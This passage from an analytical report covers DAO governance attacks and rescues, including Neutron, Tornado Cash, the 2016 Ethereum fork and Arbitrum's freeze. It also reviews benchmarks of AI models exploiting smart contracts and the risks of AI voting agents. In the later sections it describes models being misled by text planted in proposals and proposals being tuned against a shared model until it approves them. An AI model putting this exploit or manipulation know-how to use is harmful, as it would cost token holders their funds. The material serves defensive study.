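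The protection depends on who chooses the citizens. If token holders chose them, a whale could fill the second chamber with allies. If anyone could join, one person could open many accounts. In its early years, the Citizens' House relied heavily on the Optimism Foundation, the organization behind the project, to set admission rules, so the check on token holders depended partly on trust in the foundation.

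Requiring both chambers to approve every decision would also block good proposals. If each chamber independently had an 80% chance of reaching its quorum, an uncontroversial repair would pass only 64% of the time. A veto avoids this problem because citizens who do nothing let an upgrade through. But citizens have to notice a bad upgrade before their time to object runs out.

### Repairs have to wait too

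A timelock delays repairs as well as thefts. Earlier in 2026, Moonwell's holders approved a new price feed with a missing multiplication, which valued a token worth about $2,200 at $1.12. The Defiant's *Moonwell loses $8.7 million to Mamo price manipulation on Base* reports that contributors noticed within four minutes and cut the limits on the affected market to almost nothing. But correcting the price feed required a vote and a timelock, which together took five days. Moonwell was left with $1.78 million in debts that borrowers' collateral didn't cover. Some of the damage may have happened in the first four minutes, when even a much faster vote wouldn't have helped.

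Elem and Talmon measured this difference in speed in 52 well-documented emergencies. When a fixed group of key holders acted, the median time to contain the problem was about 30 minutes. Councils with a defined mandate took 60 to 90 minutes, and votes took days to weeks. The cases decided by votes had the highest success rate, but there were only five, and most involved recovering money after the immediate danger had passed.

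To compare emergency systems, Elem and Talmon add up their expected costs. With one possible type of attack, the formula is

expected cost = *K* + *p*(*td* + *b*),

where *K* is the cost of giving someone special powers, including the loss of users' trust, *p* is the chance of an attack, *t* is the time needed to stop it, *d* is the loss per hour and *b* is the disruption caused by the response.

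Suppose there is a 10% chance of an attack that drains $1 million an hour. If key holders can stop it in half an hour, the expected loss is $50,000. If stopping it takes a five-day vote, the expected loss is $12 million. Ignoring disruption, the key holders are worth having unless their special powers cost more than $11.95 million.

In the formula, an attack is equally likely whoever holds the keys, but at Drift the attackers used the keys to carry out the attack. If giving five people such powers adds a 5% chance of losing $285 million, the expected loss rises by about $14 million, which is more than the key holders save in this example. Drift's attackers also needed only 12 minutes, so key holders who reacted at the median speed would have been too late.

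A DAO can reduce this conflict by letting a small group halt activity quickly while requiring a vote and a delay for changes. Curve's emergency council, for example, can stop the creation of new reward tokens, but it can't freeze deposits or withdrawals. Someone who stole the council's keys could still cause disruption, but couldn't take depositors' money with those keys alone.

### Contracts that nobody can change

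A DAO can also limit what votes can control, which reduces the value at stake. Uniswap's token holders can direct between a tenth and a quarter of the trading fees in the exchange's V3 pools to the DAO, but they can't rewrite the pools or take the deposits, even if one whale buys every governance token. This is the strongest protection against a majority because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a proposal, holding a key or leaving in time.

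Letting a power expire prevents its abuse, but it also prevents its use in an emergency, as Balancer found in November 2025. The team could pause new trading pools for a fixed period, after which the power expired permanently. Elem and Talmon describe how an attacker exploited a flaw in several generations of pools. In the older ones, the pause period had ended and nobody could stop the theft. In newer pools, where the power was still active, Balancer paused trading and contained the loss. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a related danger, that combining AI with decentralized systems could produce "unstoppable autonomous agents".

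When a contract can't be altered, developers can still publish a corrected version and let users move to it. Lido's designers considered asking stETH holders to opt in to each new version. *LDO+stETH dual governance (continuation)* warns that this would split stETH into several tokens that were no longer interchangeable and were harder to trade, and concludes that Lido would have to accept some kind of governance for now. Lido has since built separate vaults for customers who want more control. According to Lido's description of its third version, the DAO can upgrade these vaults, but customers can opt out of the DAO's control if someone captures the DAO.

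## Who steps in when the code gives a disastrous result?

A contract that nobody can change still needs validators to run it. If enough of them agree, they can stop a blockchain, erase its latest entries or move tokens out of an address without the owner's key. In September 2026 the validators of Cosmos Hub, a blockchain that exchanges tokens with many smaller ones, used this power after someone bought control of a neighbouring chain, Neutron.

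### How $20,200 reached $9.4 million

White reports that Neutron had been in maintenance mode since June. By September its governance token, NTRN, cost less than a tenth of a cent. But two applications on the chain, the exchange Astroport and the staking service Drop, still held millions of dollars of customers' money. A multisig looked after the applications, but NTRN holders could overrule it by vote.

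*Купить власть за $20000 и украсть миллионы. Крипторынок накрыла серия атак* (Antipov, 2026) describes the attack. Proposal 9 looked like an experiment in AI and blockchain governance but contained 11 instructions to change the administrators of Astroport's and Drop's contracts. About an hour before voting closed, the attacker uploaded code with a function called "withdraw_all". About 11 minutes before the count, the attacker bought 31.62 million NTRN for $20,199 and immediately staked them. The proposal passed, and ten contracts switched to the new code, which began to empty them. The active part of the attack lasted about 24 minutes.

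The proposal was titled "AIATO: AI Agent Takeover", but the title is not evidence that an AI agent carried out the attack. A proposer can choose any title, as Beanstalk's attacker did with a supposed donation to Ukraine. Neither White nor Antipov reports any sign of an AI attacker.

Neutron met the takeover condition by a wide margin. The security firm GoPlus estimated that all the NTRN staked to protect the vote was worth about $113,000, while the vote could give access to assets worth $9.4 million. The attacker's purchase was less than a fifth of that stake, so holders of most of the staked tokens can't have voted against the proposal.

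Neutron's rules applied neither a balance snapshot at the start of voting nor a timelock to this proposal, although both are usual safeguards. The proposal was also expedited, with a shorter voting period, according to Whale Alert's *Cosmos Hub resumes after 24-hour outage following attacker stake* (2026).

### Two blockchains stop

Neutron's validators paused their chain soon after the attack. By then some of the money had reached Cosmos Hub, so the Hub's validators halted that chain too. Toon (2026), in *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack*, gives figures for where the money was during the halt:

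| Location | Approximate value |
|---|---|
| Trapped on Neutron | $5 million |
| The attacker's address on Cosmos Hub, in ATOM | $2.2 million |
| In transit through the exchange network THORChain, due to be refunded | $0.3 million |
| The attacker's address on Ethereum | $1.8 million |

Cosmos Hub restarted after nearly 25 hours. Its validators moved the attacker's ATOM, the Hub's own token, to a multisig run by validator companies, which would hold it for later return. White gives the amount as 1.73 million ATOM, but Antipov gives 1,227,121, and Toon and Whale Alert also report about 1.2 million. The lower figure fits better because, at the price Toon's figures imply, 1.73 million ATOM would have been worth about $3.2 million and the four amounts would add up to $10.3 million, more than anyone says the attacker took.

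The two halts kept about four-fifths of the money from the attacker, who still took about 89 times what the votes cost. The validators would have had to save about 99.8% of the money to make the attack unprofitable. Saving four-fifths helps the victims a great deal but does little to discourage the next attacker.

The halt also inconvenienced people who had nothing to do with Neutron. Cosmos Hub's users could not make payments or sell tokens there for a day, though nobody had exploited Cosmos Hub itself. A halt also works only if someone notices the theft in time. Toon mentions a June attack that created 40 unbacked tokens worth $3.6 million on Nomic, another project in the Cosmos family. The exchange Osmosis, which bore part of the loss, took 74 days to discover it.

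### The Ethereum fork of 2016

The best-known rescue of this kind followed the June 2016 theft from The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum. Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026) puts the loss at about 3.6 million ether, then worth $50–60 million, which was a third of the fund's capital. A flaw in the code let the attacker request another withdrawal before the contract had recorded the previous one. Under the fund's terms, its code took precedence over any description of it, so the attacker could argue that the withdrawals were valid.

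The stolen ether went into a new contract whose rules held it there for about four weeks. Ethereum's developers used the time to write software that would move the fund's ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. In an informal, non-binding vote, holders of about 87% of the ether counted were in favour, but voters held only around 5% of all ether. The change succeeded on 20 July because most validators, then called miners, installed the software, and most users and exchanges followed them. Dissenters kept the old chain going as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker still had the stolen tokens, though they were worth much less than ether on the main chain.

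Arvicco had warned that exceptions of this kind would go to people with connections. An accident in November 2017 offers some evidence on this. A user destroyed a contract that hundreds of wallets depended on, locking up about 514,000 ether. Parity, the firm that had written the contract, was led by Ethereum co-founder Gavin Wood, and many of the frozen tokens belonged to the firm or its associates. A proposal to restore the ether lost an informal vote in 2018, and Ethereum's developers never adopted it.

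So good connections were not enough. But The DAO had held about 14% of all ether and had thousands of investors, many more than lost money in the Parity accident. The number of people who wanted their money back may have mattered more than their connections.

### Steem and Hive

Ethereum's validators acted against a thief. On Steem, a social media blockchain, both sides used the same powers in a dispute over who should control the chain.

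Steem's users elected 20 main validators, called witnesses, with votes weighted by the tokens they had staked. Each account could give its full weight to each of up to 30 candidates, so a united group with more votes than its opponents could fill all 20 seats.

In February 2020 Justin Sun, the founder of the blockchain Tron, bought Steemit, the company that ran Steem's main website. The purchase included roughly a fifth of all STEEM tokens. Steemit had promised to use these for development and to keep them out of elections. The witnesses feared that Sun would break this promise, so they installed software that froze the tokens. Sun regarded the freeze as an attack on his property.

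On 2 March the exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex staked their customers' tokens and voted for Sun's candidates. The new witnesses unfroze his tokens. The customers had not agreed to this, and staked STEEM took 13 weeks to release in full. Binance's chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, said the company had thought it was supporting a routine upgrade. Binance and Huobi withdrew their votes after protests.

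Sun's opponents could not win back a secure majority, so on 20 March they started a new chain, Hive. They copied Steem's accounts, posts and balances, but left out Steemit's tokens. Two months later, Steem's witnesses took about 23.6 million STEEM, worth some $5 million, from 64 accounts, many of them belonging to Hive supporters.

Hive is good evidence that a large token holder's power over a community has limits. Sun had the tokens, the company and, for a while, the exchanges' support, but he couldn't stop users from leaving with a copy of everything they had made. Yet Steem's witnesses had frozen Sun's tokens before he had misused them, and a later set of witnesses confiscated tokens from people who had opposed him. Both groups had enough control of the software to do this, and the chain had no rule for distinguishing a rescue from a seizure.

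### Two interventions in August 2026

Validators can also erase everything recorded on a blockchain since a chosen moment. Protos, which published Toon's account, reported on 31 August 2026 that trouble at Tectonic, a lending service, had forced the blockchain Cronos to halt and rewind.

Rewinding is a cruder remedy than moving one attacker's tokens, because it undoes honest transactions along with the theft. Suppose a man sells his car for tokens an hour after the theft, and the validators then restore the record from before the theft. His payment disappears, but the buyer still has the car. The longer the validators wait, the more honest payments they have to undo, so a rewind is practical only within hours or days of the theft.

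Binance's intervention that month against a proposal aimed at a DAO's treasury didn't require changing a blockchain. According to Faridi, Binance reported that its own monitoring had detected the proposal and that the DAO had a fairly low threshold for submitting proposals.

This is Binance's own account of its success, but a large exchange could plausibly be good at this work because it can pay people to watch proposals that small holders don't have time to read. Six years earlier, Binance had helped take over Steem by backing a change it had misunderstood. An exchange that holds tokens for millions of customers can greatly help or harm a DAO, even though the DAO's members don't choose it for that role.

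### Moving ether without the key

Some newer blockchains have an official body for emergencies, such as Arbitrum's Security Council. In April 2026 an attacker tricked the project Kelp DAO into releasing about $292 million of unbacked tokens and used them as collateral to borrow ether. Travers Smith reports that 30,766 of the borrowed ether, worth about $71 million, ended up at an address on Arbitrum.

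Nine of the council's 12 members can approve an emergency change. On 21 April the council altered the contract on Ethereum through which instructions reach Arbitrum. The new version included a temporary function that could produce a transaction as if the attacker's address had sent it. The council used it to move the ether to an address under the DAO's control, then removed the function, all within one Ethereum transaction. Arbitrum kept running, and users had no warning.

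A member of the Arbitrum Security Council said the decision to freeze the stolen ETH followed "countless hours of debates", with input from law enforcement. Index.vn's *Arbitrum Security Council freezes 30000 ETH after KelpDAO exploit sparking decentralization debate* reports that the council at first considered doing nothing. Supporters argued that asking the whole DAO would have alerted the attacker. The remaining stolen assets were reportedly laundered within hours of the freeze, which supports their argument. Critics replied that a blockchain isn't truly decentralized if a few people can reverse a transaction.

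The council removed its temporary function, but it can still approve another one. Other operators have kept the tools they built in an emergency. After an attack on the blockchain Shibarium, its team gave itself the power to blacklist addresses from staking tokens, withdrawing them or collecting rewards, according to Shib's own update.

Nobody at Compound had such a power in 2021, when a proposal introduced a bug that gave users far too many COMP tokens. *Governance Risks in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs)* (Plöschberger, Buller and Ballandies, 2026) puts the potential loss at $80–90 million. Nobody could switch off the faulty code, so the repair had to wait for an ordinary vote. Meanwhile, Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, asked users to return the tokens and threatened to report those who didn't to the tax authorities, a threat he soon regretted. Many users returned their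 tokens, but Compound had to rely on their honesty and fear of the law.

### Who can be sued?

When a company harms someone, the victim can sue the company, and the law defines each director's duties. A DAO may have no legal existence, and its members may be anonymous and live all over the world. Plöschberger and colleagues point out that a DAO can be more open than a company and still leave it unclear who is responsible. Anyone can look up which address approved a harmful change, but the record doesn't show who owns the address or whether that owner had any duty to the victims.

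American courts have stepped in by applying existing legal categories to DAOs. In *CFTC v. Ooki DAO*, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a financial regulator, accused a DAO of running an unlawful trading service. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Greater risks facing DAOs and their tokenholders from recent court rulings* explains that a federal court in California decided in December 2022 that the DAO could be sued as an unincorporated association, the category used for clubs and other unregistered groups. The CFTC later won by default. It also pursued the founders by name, and Goodwin's *Court Holds All DAO Governance Token Holders Can Be Held Responsible* (2023) notes that they settled.

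Victims of a theft from bZx, the service that became Ooki, went further and sued holders of its governance token. They argued that bZx was a general partnership. The law may presume a partnership when people run a business together without setting up a company, and each partner is personally liable for its debts. In 2023 another Californian court let the claim proceed. On that theory, a person with $100 worth of tokens could be liable for a loss of millions.

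A later ruling, in a case against Lido, was narrower. Andrew Samuels had bought LDO, Lido's governance token, on an exchange and sold it at a loss. He sued the DAO and several of its investors for selling unregistered securities. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025) reports that the court found it plausible that Lido was a general partnership, even though nobody had signed a partnership agreement. The investment firms Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly could be partners because Samuels alleged that they "took an active role in its management or intended to do so". The court was deciding only whether the case could continue, so it did not rule on whether that allegation was true.

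According to CoinGeek, the judge added that ordinary holders had not all "automatically joined the partnership", because many had no meaningful way to take part in governance. Miles Jennings, a lawyer at Andreessen Horowitz's cryptocurrency arm, called the ruling a "huge blow" and warned that even a forum post could make someone liable. His warning probably overstates what the judge said, but it isn't clear how much activity would make a holder liable.

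If courts follow the Lido ruling, the law will put the most pressure on the large holders who make the decisions, and whom the voting rules often fail to constrain. But it will also give people a reason not to vote. The CFTC defined Ooki's members as the people who had voted with their tokens, and one of its own commissioners, Summer Mersinger, objected that this would discourage good governance. If cautious people stop voting, a DAO becomes cheaper for an attacker to take over.

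Many DAOs now set up a foundation or company, known as a legal wrapper, to sign contracts and limit members' liability. Plöschberger and colleagues warn that a wrapper provides little accountability if it has no control over the code. A victim may win a judgment against a foundation that can't return the money, while the people who could are not parties to the case.

### When a rescue attracts the courts

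The ability to move someone else's tokens may create legal duties. In the English case *Tulip Trading*, a claimant argued that Bitcoin's developers should help it recover bitcoin for which it had no keys. The Court of Appeal decided only that the claim was serious enough for a trial. Travers Smith, which acted in the case, thinks that whether developers owe such a duty depends on how much control they have. In another case, the English High Court ordered Oazo Apps, the company behind a service called Oasis, to use a known flaw in its contracts to recover money from the $320 million Wormhole theft of 2022, even though Oazo had not meant to have this power.

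Arbitrum's members were soon in a similar position. They planned to give the rescued ether to a fund for Kelp's victims, but Unchained reports that on 1 May 2026 a federal court in New York barred the DAO from moving it. Families with more than $877 million in unpaid judgments against North Korea had claimed the ether. Their lawyers argued that it was North Korean property, which assumes that the country was behind the theft.

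The DAO had no office, so the lawyers delivered the legal papers on its discussion forum. Gerstein, in *[Constitutional] AIP*, addressed a restraining notice and three writs to "Arbitrum DAO" in the thread where members were discussing what to do with the money. The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026) reported on 8 May that members then voted 90.96% in favor of releasing it to the fund, while the court's order still blocked the transfer.

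The code would have let the members carry out their vote, but anyone who helped might have been in contempt of court. If the council had left the ether alone, the families could have served an order only on the thief, who would have ignored it. Travers Smith adds that a council could take tokens from an innocent person by mistake, and that person might sue both the council and whoever received the tokens.

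### Do rescuers hold the real power?

One way to read these cases is that people can constrain powerful actors by refusing to accept the chain on which a DAO runs, and that an attacker cannot buy this defence. Neutron's attacker won the vote but lost most of the money. The DAO's attacker kept the stolen funds only on the chain that most people had left. At Steem, a rich buyer gained control, but many users then left. Token votes decide what a contract does, but the chain it runs on still depends on people accepting it.

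On a more sceptical reading, the rescues show that small groups were in charge all along. Companies that run validators decided to halt the chain for Neutron's victims, and they now hold the recovered tokens. Nine people could move $71 million on Arbitrum. If a small group can overrule any transaction, members depend on its judgement, much as customers depend on a bank's. The group may also be easier than thousands of voters to threaten, bribe or deceive, as Drift's council was.

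The sceptical reading fits how these rescues happened. Most depended on a few dozen people or fewer who could act within hours. They helped victims whose losses were large and visible, and left others with nothing. Solana, for example, kept running after the BonkDAO takeover.

But some operators are more constrained than others. Ethereum's developers could only propose a fork, and people who disliked it kept the old chain. Steem's users could copy the whole chain because its software and records were public. Being able to keep or copy a chain protects users, since validators who abuse their power may be left running a chain that nobody uses. Arbitrum's users had much less protection. The council acted before they knew about it, and there was no second version of Arbitrum in which the ether had not been moved.

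Leaving also becomes harder as a chain attracts more outside business. Hive's founders could copy posts and balances, but a chain that holds tokens backed by dollars in a bank can't copy the dollars. If the chain splits, the tokens' issuer must choose which version to honour, and its tokens on the other version become worthless. Exchanges have a similar influence when they choose which chain's token to list under the familiar name. Users can still refuse to follow a validator or a large token holder, but they may need the support of a few large companies for their refusal to have much effect.

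## What if the stronger party is more capable rather than richer?

In May 2023, an attacker took over Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of payments, by getting honest members to approve a proposal that did something other than what they thought. The attacker used 1.2 million votes without having bought them, whereas BonkDAO's attacker spent about $4 million on votes.

### Why open code favours the best reader

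Anyone can inspect a smart contract's code, so members can check the rules they depend on. But an attacker can also study it for months without anyone noticing, and rehearse an attack on a private copy of the blockchain, where failed attempts have no consequences.

Code can be public and still be hard to read. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects 541 real attacks on smart contracts. In 116 of them, the public could see only the contract's machine-level code, which few people can follow.

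Contracts also carry out valid instructions whether or not anyone has understood them. A bank clerk who receives a strange payment order can phone the customer, but a contract leaves no time for such a check unless its programmers added a delay. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) contrasts blockchains, where an error can cause a permanent loss, with ordinary online services such as weather sites, where an error usually produces only wrong information. Transactions are also visible while they wait to enter a block, so even when the code has no bug, a skilled trader with a fast program can spot a large purchase, buy first and profit from the rise in price.

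### How Tornado Cash lost and regained control

The malicious proposal passed on 20 May 2023. According to The Block's *Attacker uses malicious proposal to take over Tornado Cash governance*, it was supposedly the same as an upgrade that members had already approved. White reports that it appeared to penalize participants who cheated. It also contained an extra function, which the attacker used after the vote to gain the 1.2 million votes that gave them a majority.

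The attacker then took 483,000 TORN, Tornado Cash's governance token, which members had locked up to vote. The Block's *Tornado Cash DAO passes attacker's proposal to hand back control* (2023) reports that the attacker exchanged most of the tokens for 485 ether, worth about $890,000. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, notes that the attacker could also have halted part of the service but left it running.

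On 21 May, the attacker unexpectedly proposed to undo the changes and return control to the members. Unchained quotes one member, Tornadosaurus-Hex, as saying "we don't even have a choice". Another suspected the proposal was a trick to raise the price of TORN, which had fallen sharply. The proposal passed on 26 May with 517,000 votes in favour and none against. Members recovered their voting system, but not the tokens the attacker had sold.

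The rules gave members no way to force this outcome, because the attacker had more votes. Fortune (2023) suggests that the attacker probably no longer cared about governance after taking so much of the money. In the takeover condition, *C* − *R* < *pV*, a more skilled attacker can have a lower cost of control, *C*, because other people supply the votes. The chance of success, *p*, is also higher if nobody sees a reason to object.

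Feichtinger and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees that a proposal's description matches its code. Ronghui Gu, a co-founder of the security firm CertiK, told Fortune that outside experts needed to audit every proposal, but that such audits were slow and expensive and nobody in the industry did them routinely.

### How well AI models find flaws

AI could make both attackers and auditors faster. Researchers measure this on copies of real contracts, so no real money is stolen. Xiao, Killian and colleagues worked with Anthropic in 2025 to build a test from 405 contracts that attackers had robbed. They looked separately at contracts robbed after the models' training data ended, because the data might include earlier attacks. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, repeated the test with 12 newer cases and stronger models, including Anthropic's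 Claude Mythos Preview.

In February 2026, OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench, which contains 120 flaws from 40 security audits. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) then tested several models on 22 attacks that happened after the models' release. Huang and colleagues' test is the broadest of these, with separate tasks for finding, exploiting and repairing flaws.

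| Test | Flaws found | Flaws exploited | Flaws repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, 2025 | Not scored separately | Worth $4.6 million in simulation | Not tested |
| EVMbench, February 2026 | 45.6% | 72.2% | 41.5% |
| Peng and colleagues, March 2026 | 65% | None | Not tested |
| Cheng and colleagues, May 2026 | Not scored separately | All 12, worth $35 million in simulation | Not tested |
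| Huang and colleagues, June 2026 | 37.5% | 43.7% | 23.4% |

Each figure is the best model's result on that task, except the $4.6 million, which combines the results of three models. The tests differ too much to compare their percentages, but progress within a single test has been fast. The Paypers reports that the best exploitation score on EVMbench rose from 31.9% to 72.2% between two OpenAI models released about six months apart. Peng and colleagues concluded in March that models could find flaws in new contracts but not exploit them. Two months later, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 new contracts that Cheng and colleagues gave it, with eight attempts at each.

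Cheng and colleagues also calculate that the amount of money Anthropic's recent models take in simulation has doubled every 0.7 months. That figure depends heavily on how much money a few contracts happened to hold, so the number of successes is more informative. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) relays the observation that another company's model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, matches Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity tests. All these models date from June 2026 or earlier, and newer ones are probably better.

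The tests also have flaws. OpenZeppelin (2026) found that at least four of EVMbench's "high severity" problems could not be exploited in practice. Peng and colleagues add that such tests do not penalize false alarms, which would waste a human auditor's time.

Huang and colleagues' exploitation and detection scores are weak evidence that attack is easier than defence, because the model was given the flaw's location and type in the exploitation task but not in the detection task. The low repair score is better evidence, because a good repair must stop the attack without blocking ordinary users. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro produced repairs that stopped 98.9% of the attacks, but only 1.1% also let legitimate transactions through. Only 153 of the 541 contracts were designed so that their code could be replaced. For the rest, even a perfect repair would have required users to move to a new contract.

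### Cheap searches and small targets

AI also changes which targets are worth examining. In another part of the 2025 project, models searched 2,849 recently created contracts and found two previously unknown flaws, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows leading AI models racking up millions in simulated smart contract exploits*. GPT-5 took $3,694 in simulation and cost $3,476 to run, or about $1.22 per contract.

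That search barely broke even, but an occasional larger theft would make it profitable. The median theft in Huang and colleagues' collection was $49,000. At $1.22 per contract, an attacker would break even with one theft of that size for about every 40,000 contracts searched. If a human expert charged $2,000 per contract, the attacker would need one for every 25. Small or neglected DAOs that were once not worth an expert's time could therefore become targets.

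These tests measure theft through faulty code, not whether a model can capture a DAO by writing a misleading proposal, winning members' trust or choosing the best moment to buy votes. But a program that can read contracts cheaply could also look for DAOs with low quorums, no timelock and treasuries worth more than the votes needed to control them, since all of this information is public.

### Has AI helped anyone take over a DAO?

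Nobody has publicly shown that AI played a part in a DAO takeover. The proposal used against Neutron had "AI Agent Takeover" in its title, but that was only a label. Most of the takeovers of 2026 depended more on cheap votes and inattentive members than on rare technical skill, and a person could have planned them without AI.

Attackers may have used AI even though no one has proved it. A blockchain records which address sent an instruction and what the code did, but not whether a person or a model wrote the instruction. Investigators would probably need an attacker's computer, a confession or an AI company's records to find out.

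AI has been linked to one costly accident, in which a change to the code of the lending service Moonwell produced a faulty price feed. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents on blockchains, reports that a related change was labelled as made by a developer using Claude. Moonwell blamed a configuration error and did not attribute it to AI. The survey treats the accident as a failure of several layers of checking, because human reviewers, an AI reviewer and reportedly an outside auditor all missed the mistake.

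### AI agents as voters

If members don't have time to read proposals, software could read and vote for them. *DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs, including Aave, Uniswap, Lido and Arbitrum. The program collected each proposal's text, forum discussion, votes and market data, then prompted GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to choose the option that would do most for the DAO's long-term growth.

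The AI's choice matched the final result for 92.5% of proposals, compared with 76.6% for the average human voter. But on another measure in the same study, the AI scored 91.2% and people scored 90.8%. Most of the proposals were easy to predict because the winning option received 94% of the votes on average, and a program that approved everything would also have matched most results.

On the 156 contested proposals, where the winning option had at most 60% of the votes, the AI's choice matched the result only 54% of the time. It agreed with 67% of the voters but only 45% of the voting power, so it sided more often with the many small voters than with the few large ones. That could help balance the influence of whales, but GPT-4o mini is an old model, and another model might vote differently.

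How often an AI's votes match the outcome is a poor test of its judgement. The DAO's token price rose after roughly half of the proposals that the AI supported and roughly half of those that people adopted. At BonkDAO, over 99.9% of the votes supported the theft, so an AI that matched the outcome would have voted with the attacker.

Xia and colleagues reviewed five research systems for AI in governance, including this one. None had run in a working DAO with real money at stake, and no study had measured how well AI and human votes agreed during attempts to manipulate the vote. Some commercial use has begun. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) reports that on UOMI Network, agents vote on behalf of token holders according to rules recorded on the blockchain in advance. It also describes agents that draft and submit proposals.

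The same paper suggests that AI recommendations tailored to different groups could raise turnout, but this is still a prediction. Software could save small holders reading time, but they would still have to pay the transaction fee, which at Compound was often far more than they could expect to gain from voting. On Snapshot, where voting is free, an agent could make participation almost effortless. Neither recommendations nor agents would help people whose tokens are on an exchange that doesn't pass on their votes.

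An agent's votes also depend on its instructions. In *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025), models read short biographies of people and voted on policies on their behalf. The researchers told the models to act either as delegates, who follow a person's own views, or as trustees, who pursue that person's long-term interests. The same model sometimes voted differently for the same person depending on its role. Someone who writes the standard instructions for a popular voting agent could therefore influence thousands of votes without owning any tokens.

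### When many voters use the same model

A large group can correct individual mistakes if its members make them independently. Suppose 11 voters have equal votes and each has a 10% chance of misjudging a harmful proposal. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong only about 0.03% of the time. If all 11 follow the same model, they will still look like separate voters on the blockchain, but they will all make the same mistakes, and the majority will be wrong 10% of the time.

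An attacker with access to the model can make this worse by testing a draft proposal on it in private and rewriting the draft until the model recommends approval. Language models are also vulnerable to text written to mislead them, as Algithami notes, and an attacker could put such text in a proposal's description.

Members already rely on shared tools that can fail. Feichtinger and colleagues describe a bug in Tally, the website where many people cast their DAO votes. From April to August 2021, when users tried to vote against a proposal, Tally prepared transactions that voted in favour. Few users could read the transactions well enough to notice. There is no evidence that the bug changed a result, but it affected everyone who used the site to vote against something.

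Messias and Ide warn that prominent delegates tend to attract more votes whatever their views, so popularity could push voters towards one AI delegate. An AI delegate could also serve far more people than a human one, since it can write each person their own explanation. Xia and colleagues fear that a single capable agent could collect votes from many users. They cite experiments in which people delegated two to three times as often as theory predicted, and the group made worse decisions than when everyone voted.

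Competition between several models would reduce this risk if the models make different mistakes. Holders could also choose an agent that follows their own written instructions instead of a common default. But a holder who doesn't want to study proposals may not want to write instructions either.

### A cap on AI agents' share of the votes

Xia and colleagues propose a condition that they call "bounded influence". If *A* is the total voting power of all AI agents and *T* is the voting power of all participants, the condition is

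*A* ≤ *τT*,

where *τ* is a fraction that the DAO chooses. Suppose *τ* is 20% and people have 400,000 votes. AI agents can then have at most 100,000, because that makes them a fifth of the total of 500,000. Xia and colleagues want the results of votes to reflect what human members prefer, and they write that no current DAO enforces such a limit.

The choice of *T* matters a lot when turnout is low. Compound has ten million tokens, but only about 770,000 were used to vote on the average proposal in Falk and colleagues' data. A cap of 10% of all tokens would let AI agents cast a million votes, more than all voters together usually cast. To protect human voters, the cap would have to be a percentage of the votes cast on each proposal.

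The cap is harder to enforce than to define, because a DAO would need to know which accounts belong to AI agents, and an operator can give an agent a new account that looks like anyone else's. Xia and colleagues therefore conclude that the cap requires an identity system that can resist Sybil attacks, which no current standard guarantees. If a DAO only asked operators to register their agents, the cap would restrain only those who did.

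Cryptography could help with part of this. Xia and colleagues describe a method that can prove in under 15 minutes that a language model with 13 billion parameters produced a particular output. This is too slow for trading, but fast enough for a vote that lasts three days. The proof could show that a registered agent used the model its operator advertised, but not that an ordinary-looking account had no AI behind it.

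A DAO could avoid having to detect AI by verifying people instead and applying the cap to all unverified accounts. If *τ* is 20% and there are 400,000 verified votes and 600,000 unverified ones, the unverified votes would count as 100,000 in total, or one-sixth of a vote each. Operators could no longer gain influence by hiding their agents among unverified accounts.

But if few people verify, this cap makes the DAO easier to capture. Suppose verified members have only 4,000 votes, and everyone else opposes an attacker who has one valid credential. Without the cap, the attacker needs more than 604,000 tokens to defeat the verified and unverified voters together. With the cap, fewer than 7,000 are enough, because the cap discounts almost all of the opposing votes. The danger is realistic because very few of Goldfinch's tokens were registered to vote.

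Even a perfect identity check would not detect a person who lets an AI agent use their account, or who votes as a chatbot recommends. So a cap might limit agents' formal share of the votes without much reducing their influence. It could also exclude useful agents, such as one that votes only to reject proposals whose code doesn't match their description.

### A reader for every voter

The best argument for AI in DAO governance is that it could give every member expert help reading proposals. *Domain Specific Benchmarks for Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of a DAO member who asks a model what a complicated change would mean instead of reading a 50-page document. In Huang and colleagues' test, the model most successful at finding flaws cost $1.30 per contract. At that price, checking nine proposals would cost about $12, so Gu's objection that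 audits are too slow and expensive would be much weaker.

In several takeovers, people could have found warning signs by checking the proposal before it took effect. At Tornado Cash, comparing the proposal with the earlier one would have revealed an added function, even if its purpose was unclear. At Beanstalk, a program could have warned members that the harmful proposal pointed to an address with no code. BonkDAO's proposal included an instruction to send the treasury away, and this was visible for six days before the proposal took effect.

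Models would still miss some attacks. The best model in Huang and colleagues' test scored 37.5% at finding flaws. Checking whether a short proposal matches its description should usually be easier than searching an entire contract, but models can make mistakes there too. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026) used language models to classify proposals and flag text that steered voters towards one option. The models failed to process some proposals correctly and occasionally returned the wrong number of voting options.

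Using several models would catch more problems than using one. If three models each found 37.5% of flaws independently, together they would find about 76%. The real figure would be lower, because models tend to find the same easy flaws. In Peng and colleagues' test, all or nearly all of the models detected the same six of the 22 flaws.

A warning is also useless unless members can act on it. When software detected the attempt to take over hyUSD, the other holders had enough votes to defeat it. Even with a warning, BonkDAO's members might not have gathered 882 billion tokens before the deadline. AI readers would therefore work best alongside a timelock and someone who can cancel a proposal.

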